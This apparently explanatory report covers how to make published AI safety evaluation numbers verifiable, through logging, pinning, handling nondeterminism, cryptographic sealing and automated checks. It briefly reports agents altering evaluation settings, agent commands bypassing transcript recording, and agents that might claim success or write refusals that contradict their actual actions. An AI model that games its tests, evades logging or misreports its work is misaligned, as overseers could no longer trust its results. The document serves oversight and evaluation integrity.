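The messages in the log are Inspect's version of the conversation, which could differ from what it sent to the model. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw API request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. These records will catch a mistake in the setup but may miss one that starts halfway through the run. For a published number, the developer should turn on raw logging for every call. Logs can reach several gigabytes, but UK AISI reports that recent changes made logs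 of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

The log also needs the harness version, because harnesses have bugs. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records that, until a fix in early October, two of Inspect's built-in graders could give a perfect score when the expected answer reduced to an empty string. Another fix later that month stopped logged messages from changing when an agent edited them afterwards.

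### Pinning the code, the test items and the model

Pinning something means recording an identifier, usually a hash, that can refer to only one version of it. For code, Inspect records the commit, a hash from the version-control program Git that identifies one saved state of the code. It also records whether the working copy was "dirty", meaning that it contained changes or extra files that were not in the commit. If it was dirty, the commit no longer guarantees which code ran, so a strict check would reject the log even if the only difference was a stray file of notes.

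Many tests run inside a container, a package that holds a program and the software it depends on. Engineers often identify a container image by a tag such as "latest", but the image's owner can later move that tag to a different image. The image's digest is a hash, so it always refers to the same image. Inspect records the type of sandbox and its configuration file, and the developer should put the digest in that file.

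Inspect records the dataset's name and location, the number of items and their IDs, but it has no field for a hash of the dataset. The log also contains the text of each item, so a program can hash those texts and compare the result with the hash in the claim. But the log lists files supplied with an item only by name, so the developer needs to hash those separately.

The exact model is harder to record. Inspect records a name such as "openai/gpt-4", but a company can change the weights, safeguards or system prompt behind a product name at any time. A dated name is better, but an outsider still has to trust the company not to change what it refers to. A developer testing its own model can hash the weight files and record the hash in Inspect's general metadata field, along with a list of active safeguards.

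Outside testers can't hash a model's weights because they don't have access to them. The best they can do is keep the ID that the provider assigns to each request, which Inspect has logged since early October even without full logging. If the provider keeps good records, it could use the ID to look up which model snapshot produced the response.

The model that answers may not be the one the tester requested, as when a biology request to Fable 5 falls back to another model. The Inspect evaluation framework records fallbacks for each item, so a checker can separate out the replies that came from another model.

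### Why a rerun may give different replies

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the same model often gives different replies to the same prompt.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open-weight Qwen3 model gave 80 different replies when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

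The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first sum, the 0.1 is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to a much larger number. Rounding gives the same result each time if the additions happen in the same order, but a server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch may change that order. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

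The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a higher probability than "have" in one run (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" led in another (46.65% to 46.64%). Once one token differs, the rest of the reply can differ too.

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across these combinations, equivalent to fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On MATH-500, a much larger test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

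Such differences will probably mostly cancel out in a refusal rate based on thousands of prompts. A test with about 50 long conversations is more sensitive to them, especially if the simulated user and the grader are also language models.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve the problem because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls the random choice between tokens but not the numerical differences in their probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) therefore compares the probabilities across runs, which can reveal a shift before any token changes. Logging these probabilities would help a checker interpret a rerun. Rounding is a likely explanation if the two replies diverge where the top tokens were nearly tied, but the checker should suspect a different model or prompt if they diverge where one token originally had nearly all the probability.

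Developers can also make inference deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes another system, LLM-42, which makes only selected requests deterministic, so the slowdown depends on how many requests need it. A developer could use a similar system to make only its safety tests deterministic.

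Yuan and colleagues instead recommend 32-bit arithmetic for single runs at temperature zero. Using it reduced the 9.15 points on AIME'24 to zero and the 1.04 points on MATH-500 to 0.12.

Thinking Machines Lab's method guarantees identical replies only on the same hardware and software versions. The log should therefore include the type and number of GPUs, the numerical precision and the inference software. Inspect has no dedicated fields for the hardware, so these details would also go in the metadata.

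### Recomputing before rerunning

Rerunning an evaluation in good faith can give a different result, so a checker should start with the steps whose results should match exactly. The first is to recompute the published rate from the stored grades, which needs only arithmetic.

The next step is to grade the stored replies again. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* describes how Inspect can apply a grader to a finished log without calling the tested model. If the grader is a simple program, such as one that looks for an encrypted file, every grade should match the original. If it is a language model, a few borderline grades may change.

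Both steps take much less work than a rerun, but only a rerun gives any evidence that the stored replies came from the named model.

Some metrics are defined in the test's own code, and recomputing them from the log can mean running that code. UK AISI advises allowing this only for trusted logs, so an outside auditor should do it on an isolated machine.

### What agent tests add

An agent acts through tools, so its replies are only part of what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In a safety test, an agent could write a refusal after deleting the files. The developer should save the relevant files and databases at the end of each attempt, before Inspect cleans up the sandbox.

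The computing resources in the sandbox can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than with strict limits, partly because infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Above about three times the recommended resources, success rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could use approaches that needed more memory.

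Anthropic recommends specifying both the resources each container is guaranteed and the resource limit at which the system shuts it down. This is especially important in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a tight memory limit could make a model look safer than it is.

Limits on time and tokens have a similar effect. An agent that ran out of tokens halfway through an attack should not count as having refused. Inspect's logs record which limit, if any, stopped each attempt. Operators can also change some limits during a run, and the logs record who made each change, when and why. After such a change, a checker who read only the starting settings would have the wrong limits for later items.

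The log should list the version of each tool and the network addresses the agent could reach. If the agent used the web, the log should also include the pages it received, because they may change. When Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 tasks, the largest gains were on tasks that agents had failed because something the task relied on had changed, the resources were unsuitable or the specification was faulty. Anthropic has noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, probably because its API responds more slowly when busy, though it hasn't measured the effect formally.

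Even with all this recorded, a single run is an unreliable basis for an agent's score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they chose. A developer should keep the logs of all its runs so that readers can see whether the published score was typical. In *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Marten sets a useful example by basing everything in the benchmark's announcement on stored benchmark data.

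Developers should keep the log in a location the tested model cannot write to, because agents at OpenAI altered evaluation settings in July 2026. The harness must also record everything the agent does. In late October, UK AISI fixed a flaw that had let an agent's commands bypass Inspect's transcript recording.

### How common failures show up

UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error during scoring and one grade that Inspect couldn't parse. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two. A checker can detect the missing items by comparing the number of scored items with the number planned.

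The same comparison might explain the odd 89.00% refusal rate in Anthropic's coding-agent test. If one run was lost, leaving 609, then 542 refusals would give that rate.

Larger losses also happen. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that infrastructure issues led OpenAI to run only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for its o3 and o4-mini models. A model's score on the full test could fall anywhere in a range of 4.6 percentage points, depending on how it would have done on the other 23.

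When an item is run more than once, averaging the scores can hide a run that wasn't graded. If one run is correct and Inspect couldn't grade the other, the default average is a perfect score with nothing marked as missing. The checker therefore has to count individual runs as well as items.

**Silent retries.** Inspect can rerun an item after an error. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* warns that this may bias the result, because items that tend to cause errors get more attempts. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and half of those replies crash the grader. If the harness reruns each crashed item until it gets a grade, the published rate of harmful replies will be about 5%.

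Inspect keeps the original errors with each retried item, so a checker can compare the results of retried items with the rest. If someone restarts a whole test, Inspect creates a new log with the same task ID. The developer should keep both logs and check that the cleanup option, which deletes interrupted logs, is off.

**A grader updated midway.** The log may contain two grader versions or two sets of grading instructions. If the provider changed the model behind an unchanged name, the only sign might be a sudden shift in the failure rate partway through the run. Chance or harder items later in the run could also cause such a shift. The developer can fix the inconsistency by regrading all the stored replies with one pinned version. By default, Inspect adds the new scores beside the old ones. It can also overwrite them, but developers should avoid this because it removes the evidence of the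 change.

When the harness supplies the system prompt, the prompt appears among the logged messages. A program can detect a changed prompt by hashing it for each conversation and counting the different hashes. If the test is supposed to use one prompt, there should be only one hash.

A harness can't log a prompt that a product adds on its own servers, as claude.ai does. Anthropic would have to record that prompt's hash on the server for every conversation. Readers could then tell whether the 94% result on the suicide and self-harm test was measured before or after Anthropic revised the prompt.

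## Sealing the record so that it cannot be changed later

A test log is an ordinary file that whoever holds it can edit. Months after a test, Anthropic could regrade a conversation, replace the old log and forget that an earlier version existed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls a model card a disclosure rather than a verifiable credential, because it has no cryptographic link to the deployed model. The numbers in a card have no such link to their logs either. Sealing a record fixes its contents, signer and date, so anyone can detect a later change.

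### Hashes and signatures

The hashes that identify a snapshot or a set of test items can also show whether a log has changed. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If Anthropic published the hash of its log for the 60% figure now and released the log next year, readers could hash the released file and confirm that it had not changed. The hash alone would not show who made the file.

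A digital signature identifies the signer. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file.

Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that a signed record may still be false or incomplete, and that the signer can still delete the whole record. A developer that signs its own log can also sign a different version later with the same key. Both versions would pass the signature check, and a reader who saw only the second would have no reason to suspect that there was a first.

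### Public logs

One way to seal the record is to enter it in an append-only public log, which anyone can read. The log's operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without detection. The best-known logs of this kind list the certificates that identify websites to browsers. *RFC 9162* specifies how these logs work.

The operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until only one hash, the root, remains. A change to any entry would change the root.

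Suppose a log has seven entries. To prove that the fourth is included, the operator supplies three hashes: one for the third entry, one covering the first two and one covering the last three. The reader combines them with the hash of the fourth entry and should get the published root. Even in a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 20 hashes.

The operator can also prove that it did not change the old entries when the log grew from four entries to seven. It supplies the hash covering the three new entries, and the reader checks that combining this hash with the old root produces the new root.

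A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. Independent organisations can reduce this risk by keeping copies of the signed roots and comparing them.

The IETF's *RFC 9943*, an internet standard, extends the idea from website certificates to signed statements about software and potentially other products. The log operator returns a signed receipt for each statement and records when it added the statement, so a developer can't backdate one. A developer can correct a statement by registering a new one, but the old one stays in the log. Claude Fable 5's two different scores on the suicide and self-harm test would both be on record with their dates. If the material is secret, the developer can register just a hash of it. According to the IETF, a log doesn't prevent people from making dishonest statements,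 but it makes them accountable for those statements.

Signatures may not stay secure forever. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the algorithms. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. Anyone who breaks a signature scheme can forge records that look old. A public log makes this harder, because the forger would also have to insert the record among the log's earlier entries.

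Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Developers should therefore sign with one of the NIST standards, not just any scheme described as post-quantum. They should also be able to replace an algorithm later. The IETF standard makes this easier by letting a log issue new receipts for old statements.

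### What software supply-chain tools can and cannot tie together

Software companies already seal records of how they build their programs. With a tool called in-toto, each participant in a build signs a statement of what it did and which files it used and produced. A checker compares these statements with a list of the intended steps. *SoK* (2024), a survey of such defences, points out that in-toto does not connect the signing keys to identities.

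Another tool, Sigstore, makes that connection. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how the publisher logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate and signs the file. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log. With this process, nobody has to guard a signing key for years.

in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a signed claim as having a subject, which is a file identified by its hash, and a statement about that file. in-toto also has a ready-made type for test results, with lists of passed and failed tests. If Anthropic's figure came from 50 conversations, it could make the log the subject, list 30 conversations as passed and 20 as failed, and sign the claim through Sigstore.

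This would tie the score to the log and the log to Anthropic, but it would not tie the log to a run of the model, so invented transcripts would still pass every check. Keita and Homan make the same criticism of both tools, saying that they do not bind a numeric result to the computation that produced it. The format is adequate for a claim that a particular run produced a result, but the tools would also need a witness to the run who is independent of the developer.

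An attack in May 2026 showed how a witness can fail. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for build records, describes how attackers got their code into the automated build of TanStack, a family of JavaScript packages. The code stole a login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious package files with valid signatures. The build records correctly named the project, the build service and the workflow.

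A build service that met SLSA's stricter level would have blocked this attack, because it isolates builds from one another and keeps signing credentials out of their reach. Safety tests need the same separation, so that neither the test code nor an agent under test can reach the signing key. The builds that published the malicious files also ended with the status "failure", and a checker should likewise question any score from a failed run.

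### Experiment nonrepudiation

Keita and Homan want conferences to require a witness for every reported result. A system that provides experiment nonrepudiation, meaning a record of a real run that the author cannot later alter or deny, must have six properties:

- *Passivity*: the observer does not change the computation.
- *Data blindness*: the observer never has access to the dataset.
- *Execution-binding*: the record links the numbers to a particular run, including hardware activity that fits the claim.
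- *Tamper-evidence*: any change to the record invalidates the signature.
- *Author-key separation*: someone with no stake in the result holds the signing key.
- *Independent verifiability*: anyone can check the record without trusting the author.

Author-key separation matters most for system cards, because a developer with its own signing key can sign as many versions as it likes.

Keita and Homan also state the guarantee formally. Let *R* be the observer's record of the run and σ the signature on its hash. If a forger submits a different pair, *R*\* and σ\*, then

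P(the pair passes verification and *R*\* ≠ *R*) ≤ ε<sub>sig</sub> + ε<sub>hash</sub>.

The terms on the right are the probabilities of forging a signature and of finding two records with the same hash, and both are practically zero. But the formula only covers changes to *R*. If a machine was set up to give the observer false information, *R* was wrong from the start and will still pass the check.

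### K-Veritas, step by step

Keita and Homan built a tool called K-Veritas to show that their proposal is workable. It seals a run as follows:

1. The author types `kveritas run --seal --` before the usual command.
2. K-Veritas starts the script, records everything it prints and hashes the source files before and after the run. It also samples processor, memory, GPU and disk activity.
3. It extracts the metrics from the printed text.
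4. At the end, it computes one SHA-256 hash over the whole session and sends only those 64 characters to a remote attestation service.
5. The service signs the hash with a private key that the author never holds.
6. K-Veritas writes a signed PDF report and an archive of the source files, which anyone can verify.

The sealed metric is whatever the script printed, so a script that printed "refusal rate 99%" without testing anything would receive a valid seal. Readers could discover this from the archived code, but K-Veritas lets authors withhold files and include only their hashes. If a developer withheld its grading script, readers could not check whether the script had calculated the score.

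One public record covers a reproduction of llama2.c, a small open-source project for training language models. On October 8, 2026, a model with 15 million parameters was trained on short stories for 2 hours and 23 minutes on one GPU. The record gives the final validation loss (the model's prediction error on text held back from training) as 1.1907, along with the random seed, peak GPU use of 99%, and hashes of the code, output and data. It lists one run, which the author kept, and no failures.

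Because the record is public, outsiders can look for inconsistencies. Keita and Homan write that K-Veritas samples the hardware every second, which would give 8,580 samples for this run, but the record lists 7,200. The record of another run, which lasted 5 minutes and 15 seconds, lists 3,136 samples, about ten per second. K-Veritas may sample faster than Keita and Homan describe and limit how many samples it keeps. Nothing suggests that the training was fake, but the record should show whether the 7,200 samples cover the whole run.

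A third record covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds and used almost no processor time. K-Veritas reports that it had too little hardware data to determine whether the activity was consistent with one real computation. Safety tests through an API would have much the same problem, because the model runs on the company's servers while the test machine mostly waits. The hardware data from a real test would therefore look much like that from a script reading out prepared replies.

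K-Veritas can also record what an agent does. It logs every action of the chosen types, such as tool calls, before the action takes effect. Each log entry includes the previous entry's hash, so deleting or reordering an entry breaks the chain from that point on.

### Which attacks a software-only seal stops

Keita and Homan list the attacks that designers of a system like theirs should consider. The table shows how a software-only seal fares against each one.

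| Attack | Does the seal stop it? |
|---|---|
| Editing a number in the paper or card | Yes, if someone compares it with the record |
| Editing the log | Yes, once the record has a seal |
| Publishing the best of many runs | Partly: it counts runs under the observer |
| Faking the computation | Only crude fakes |
| Compromising the operating system | No |
| Stealing the signing key | No |

The developer has to seal the log at the end of the run. If they wait until publication day, any edits made in the weeks before become part of the official record.

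Hardware data would expose someone who claimed to have trained a large model while the GPU sat idle. A more careful person could cheat by running heavy but irrelevant computation and printing the desired number. Keita and Homan argue that this would take most of the work of real research. Their argument is plausible for training a model but less so for a safety test, where replaying prepared responses takes little effort.

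A compromised operating system or malicious firmware can report false hardware activity to K-Veritas. Keita and Homan acknowledge that a program running on top of either cannot prevent this, and they plan to add evidence from the hardware itself.

Anyone who stole the signing key could sign anything. Changing keys regularly, auditing the service and spreading the work over several services would limit the harm. K-Veritas also keeps a public ledger of what its service has signed, so a report signed with a stolen key would have no matching entry unless the thief also controlled the ledger.

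### The best of many runs

A seal on one run doesn't show whether the developer discarded others. Keita and Homan address this with run anchoring, in which K-Veritas registers every run with the attestation service when it ends, even if it crashes or is interrupted. The sealed record then includes the number of runs that took place and the number the author kept. K-Veritas has to register each run when it ends, because an author who could register runs later would know which ones to leave out.

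A run count lets readers estimate how far a score could have risen by luck. If a developer ran a test like Anthropic's suicide and self-harm test twice on a model with a true rate of 60% and published the better result, it would report about 64% on average. The best of five runs would average about 68%.

The run count is a crude measure because developers discard many runs for innocent reasons, such as a wrong file path. A developer with 39 debugging runs and one real run would look worse than one that ran the full test three times and chose the best score. The log should also include each run's status, the number of items completed and a hash of the results. An auditor could then ask for the discarded scores and check them against the hashes to confirm that they are the originals.

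A developer can also be selective within a single run. It could keep adding conversations until the rate looked good, or grade the stored replies with three rubrics and report the most favourable result. The record could still list just one run of the model.

Preregistration can prevent this. The developer writes a plan before the test and puts its hash in a public log. For the 60% figure, the plan would specify the snapshot, scenarios, simulated user, rubric, number of conversations, how to count failed runs and which run to publish. Once the developer releases the plan, readers can use the log's dates to confirm that the plan came before the result, and can compare the result with the plan. The developer could still depart from the plan for a good reason, but it would have to explain why. If it never published a result, the plan's hash would remain in the log, and anyone could ask about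 it.

Keita and Homan consider preregistration a complement to their proposal. A preregistered plan commits the researcher to a method but doesn't show that the reported numbers came from following it.

Neither method covers runs made outside the observer. K-Veritas counts only the commands an author starts with it, so an author could run the plain command 20 times first. Keita and Homan admit this and say preregistration reduces the problem without eliminating it.

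Registering a test plan helps more if the registered run uses new scenarios. Suppose a model snapshot with a true rate of 60% scores 74% by luck in a private test, and the developer then registers a plan and tests the same snapshot again. With new scenarios, the expected score returns to 60% because the luck doesn't carry over. If the scenarios are the same and the software is fully deterministic, the second run would repeat the 74%. The plan should therefore require new scenarios, ideally drawn by an outside party after registration. The developer could still use its private runs to choose which kind of test to register.

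An outside party can count every test run if all the runs go through it. LMArena hosted Meta's private tests of Llama 4, so it could count them all. No outsider can do this when a developer tests its own model on its own servers.

### Objections

Keita and Homan reply to the objection that sealing adds work by saying that researchers only have to add a prefix to a command, which is about as much trouble as adding a logging library. This is fair for a script on one machine, but a system card may draw on hundreds of tests spread over many servers, and someone would have to keep the observer working on all of them. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore users, gives some idea of what to expect. Participants liked Sigstore's simple workflow and valued the public log, but six reported difficulties with the log's constraints and one with the burden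 of monitoring it.

Keita and Homan also argue that the cost of leaving results unverified is far greater. They may be right, but they give no figures.

For companies worried about trade secrets, they propose a minimal tier that covers only the final metrics, timestamps, software framework versions and random seeds. This is too little for a safety number, because Anthropic could meet that tier's requirements for the 60% figure without disclosing the number of conversations, the grader or the system prompt.

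They give more weight to the worry that a central attestation server would have too much power over which results count as legitimate. They want an independent non-profit to maintain the standard and several organisations to run attestation services. They also say the seal should only be advisory, so that "a paper without an attestation can still be accepted". But in the final phase of their adoption plan, conferences would reject such papers without review or flag them for extra scrutiny.

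Using several services is the more convincing safeguard, because no single operator could then block or erase a statement. The IETF standard already allows an issuer to register the same statement with more than one log. K-Veritas had only 43 public records in October, and the planned network of independent services has not been built yet.

Keita and Homan concede that determined cheats will find ways around the system, but argue that it would make cheating harder. Now, an author can invent a result with a text editor. They say that with a seal, the author would have to run real computation or compromise the kernel, the core of the operating system.

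A seal would make cheating harder, but probably not by much. K-Veritas runs on the author's computer, and the signing service receives only a hash. If somebody modified the program to hash an invented record, the service could not detect the forgery from the hash. Modifying the program would take some skill, but less than compromising a kernel.

### When the developer owns the hardware

A company that tests its own model controls almost everything the observer relies on. Its engineers install the operating systems, so they could use ordinary administrator access to do what Keita and Homan classify as an attack. They also run the harness, the model servers and the network between them. During development they may have good reasons to run the same test hundreds of times, so a complete run count is hard to collect and even harder to interpret.

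A seal from an outside service would still be useful because the company couldn't change a result unnoticed after the run ended. To fake a result, the company would have to invent the whole record on the day of the test, before knowing what critics would ask. Its employees or other records might also contradict the invented version later.

An outside organisation could go further by running the harness itself and sending the prompts through the API. It would then have its own copy of every reply and its own count of the runs. It would still have to rely on the company to say which snapshot produced the replies, unless the chips running the model could provide a signed statement identifying it.

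## Writing the automatic checks, with one number worked through

Once a test log is sealed, a program can check the published number against the log. The company, models and figures in this example are invented. In the card for a new model, Example-2, the company writes, "99.2% of responses to harmful requests were harmless." It adds that Example-2 is safer than its predecessor, Example-1.

The company planned to send 1,250 harmful prompts to the model four times each, for a total of 5,000 responses. Fifty runs failed because of timeouts and other errors. A language model graded the other 4,950 responses and judged 4,910 harmless and 40 harmful.

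### The evidence record

The record is in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled fields that most programming languages can read. It shows only the first few characters of each hash.

```json
{
  "claim": {
    "text": "99.2% of responses to harmful requests were harmless",
    "location": "section 4.1",
    "value": 99.2,
    "decimals": 1,
    "interval": null,
    "comparison": "safer than Example-1"
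  },
  "metric": {"unit": "response", "rule": "harmless / graded"},
  "test": {"prompts": 1250, "samples": 4, "items_hash": "8c1f..."},
  "counts": {"failed": 50, "harmless": 4910, "harmful": 40},
  "model": {"tested": "b27e...", "released": "b27e..."},
  "settings": {
    "system_prompt": "none",
    "safeguards": "off",
    "temperature": 1.0,
    "max_tokens": 4096
  },
  "grader": {
    "version": "grader-3",
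    "instructions_hash": "51d0...",
    "harmful_labelled": 100,
    "harmful_caught": 80,
    "harmless_labelled": 1000,
    "harmless_flagged": 0
  },
  "runs": [
    {"id": "r1", "status": "crashed", "responses": 212},
    {"id": "r2", "status": "complete", "published": true}
  ],
  "log": {"file": "r2.log", "hash": "e94a..."}
}
```

The log has one row for each planned response, with the prompt's ID, the sample number, the status and the grade. For Example-1, the company kept only the totals and settings from a similar record, not the individual grades.

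### The rules

In the pseudocode below, `block` stops the company from publishing the number, `block comparison` stops only the claim about the predecessor, and `warn` adds a note beside the number.

```
# 1. Every required field has a value or a permitted reason
block if any required field is empty

# 2. The files are the ones the record names
block if hash(file) != recorded hash, for any file

# 3. The score follows from the individual grades
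harmless = number of log rows graded "harmless"
harmful  = number of log rows graded "harmful"
score    = 100 * harmless / (harmless + harmful)
block if these counts differ from the recorded counts

# 4. Every planned response is in the log exactly once
block if log IDs != planned IDs, or any ID appears twice
warn  if any run failed

# 5. The card rounds the score correctly
block if round(score, decimals) != value in card

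# 6. The company tested the model it released
block if tested hash != released hash
         and the card does not explain the difference

# 7. Both models had the same test and settings
block comparison if items, settings or grader differ

# 8. The card gives an interval that allows for repeated prompts
warn  if it does not, and supply one

# 9. People have checked the grader
warn  if there are no error rates, or if they change the score

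# 10. The record lists every registered run
block if recorded runs != runs in the public log

# 11. The data support the comparison
block comparison if the interval for the difference includes zero
```

For the invented claim, the program would report the following.

| Rule | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fields | All filled, except the optional interval | Pass |
| 2. Hashes | All match | Pass |
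| 3. Score | 4,910 of 4,950 is 99.19% | Pass |
| 4. Planned responses | 4,950 graded and 50 failed | Warning |
| 5. Rounding | 99.19% rounds to 99.2% | Pass |
| 6. Snapshot | Tested and released hashes match | Pass |
| 7. Settings | Same for both models | Pass |
| 8. Interval | None in the card | Warning |
| 9. Grader | Missed 20 of 100 harmful replies | Warning |
| 10. Runs | Two registered, both listed | Pass |
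| 11. Comparison | Difference could easily be chance | Block comparison |

### Recomputing the score

Rule 3 starts from the rows of the log because the totals in the record could match and still be wrong. Rule 4 compares IDs because a log with one response missing and another entered twice would still have 5,000 rows.

The result depends on how the company treats the 50 failed runs. Leaving them out gives 99.19%, counting them as harmless gives 99.20%, and counting them as harmful gives 98.2%. The first two are both 99.2% when printed to one decimal place, so readers need the metric rule in the record to tell which method the company used.

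Most of the 50 failed runs probably had nothing to do with harm, but if all of them would have produced harmful responses, the harmful rate would rise from 0.8% to 1.8%. The warning should print the worst-case non-harmful rate, 98.2%. The company could usually clear the warning by rerunning the 50 requests and logging the new attempts.

Individual grades also make a published score easier to correct. In a revision to the Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered a score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Its software had flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. Losing three correct answers on a test of about 1,250 problems would lower the score by 0.24 points, so the correction looks plausible, and an outsider with a table of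 grades could confirm it.

### How uncertain the score is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For a yes-or-no grade, the standard error of a rate *p* from *n* independent responses is

*SE* = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The harmful rate is 40 out of 4,950, or 0.81%, and its standard error is 0.127 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.56% to 1.06%.

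But four responses to the same prompt are not independent, because a prompt that gets one harmful response is more likely than the others to get another. If the four responses always agreed, the test would be only as informative as about 1,240 single responses. The standard error would double, and the interval would run from 0.31% to 1.31%.

The true interval probably lies between these extremes, and a program can calculate it from the log. Miller's method, known as clustered standard errors, groups the responses by prompt. If prompt *c* has *n<sub>c</sub>* graded responses, of which *k<sub>c</sub>* are harmful, the formula amounts to

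*SE* = (1/*n*) √( Σ (*k<sub>c</sub>* − *n<sub>c</sub>p*)² ).

If the 40 harmful responses came from 20 prompts, two from each, the interval would be about 0.46% to 1.16%. The totals in the card aren't enough to compute this interval, because they don't show which prompts the harmful responses came from.

The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. On another reading test, RACE-H, it grew by only 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by resampling. Its program repeatedly draws whole questions at random from the results, with all their paraphrases, and measures how much the score varies.

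The program should also record which type of interval it used, because the simple formula can give impossible values when the rate is near 0% or 100%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that takes a table of individual results and offers the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. For 40 harmful responses out of 4,950, treated as independent, the Wilson interval is 0.59% to 1.10%, which is close to what the simple formula gives.

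A confidence interval in a card can be too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) points out that OpenAI computed the intervals in its GPT-5 card by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. OpenAI noted that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Such an interval shows how much the score would vary if the company reran the same prompts. The claim in the invented card is about "harmful requests" in general, so its interval must also allow for the choice of prompts.

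### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The company's staff labelled 100 harmful replies and 1,000 harmless ones to check the grader. It caught 80 of the harmful replies and flagged none of the harmless ones. If it did equally well in the test, the 40 harmful replies it found were four-fifths of the real number, which would be 50, a rate of 1.01%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen:

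true harmless rate = (*p̂* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1).

Here *p̂* is the share of responses the grader judged harmless, *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of harmful responses it catches, and *q*<sub>1</sub> is the share of harmless responses it passes. With *p̂* = 0.9919, *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.8 and *q*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the result is 0.9899, so the card's 99.2% becomes 99.0%.

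When harm is rare, false alarms can matter even more than missed cases. If the grader also flagged 0.5% of harmless replies, the corrected harmful rate would fall from 1.01% to 0.39%. This is why the company needed so many harmless replies for its check. If it had labelled only 100 and the grader had flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. That is nearly four times the share flagged in the whole test, so all 40 flagged replies could have been false alarms.

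Lee and colleagues also provide an interval that allows for the limited size of the grader check. For the invented test, it runs from about 0.54% to 1.37%, again treating the responses as independent. Their method can start with as few as ten labelled harmful replies and ten labelled harmless ones, then calculate how to split the remaining labels between the two kinds to make the interval as short as possible.

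The correction matters especially if the company wants to claim that a rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to adjust the limit for the grader's errors before testing the claim. If the limit is 1%, a grader that misses a fifth of harmful replies would flag only 0.8% of responses from a model whose true rate is 1%. The invented model's 0.81% is slightly above that, so the test provides no evidence that its true rate is below 1%.

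All of this assumes a single grader, and another might have judged the same responses differently. Messing had three language models grade 141 responses from a public safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between graders over particular responses added another 16.7%. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small.

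If the same were true of the invented test, its margin would grow from 0.25 points to between 0.5 and 0.8. The wider margin would show how far the score might move with other graders and prompts. Checking what this grader found doesn't require it, but a reader who wants to know how often the model causes harm should probably prefer it. Messing estimates that using three graders and three prompt wordings would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost.

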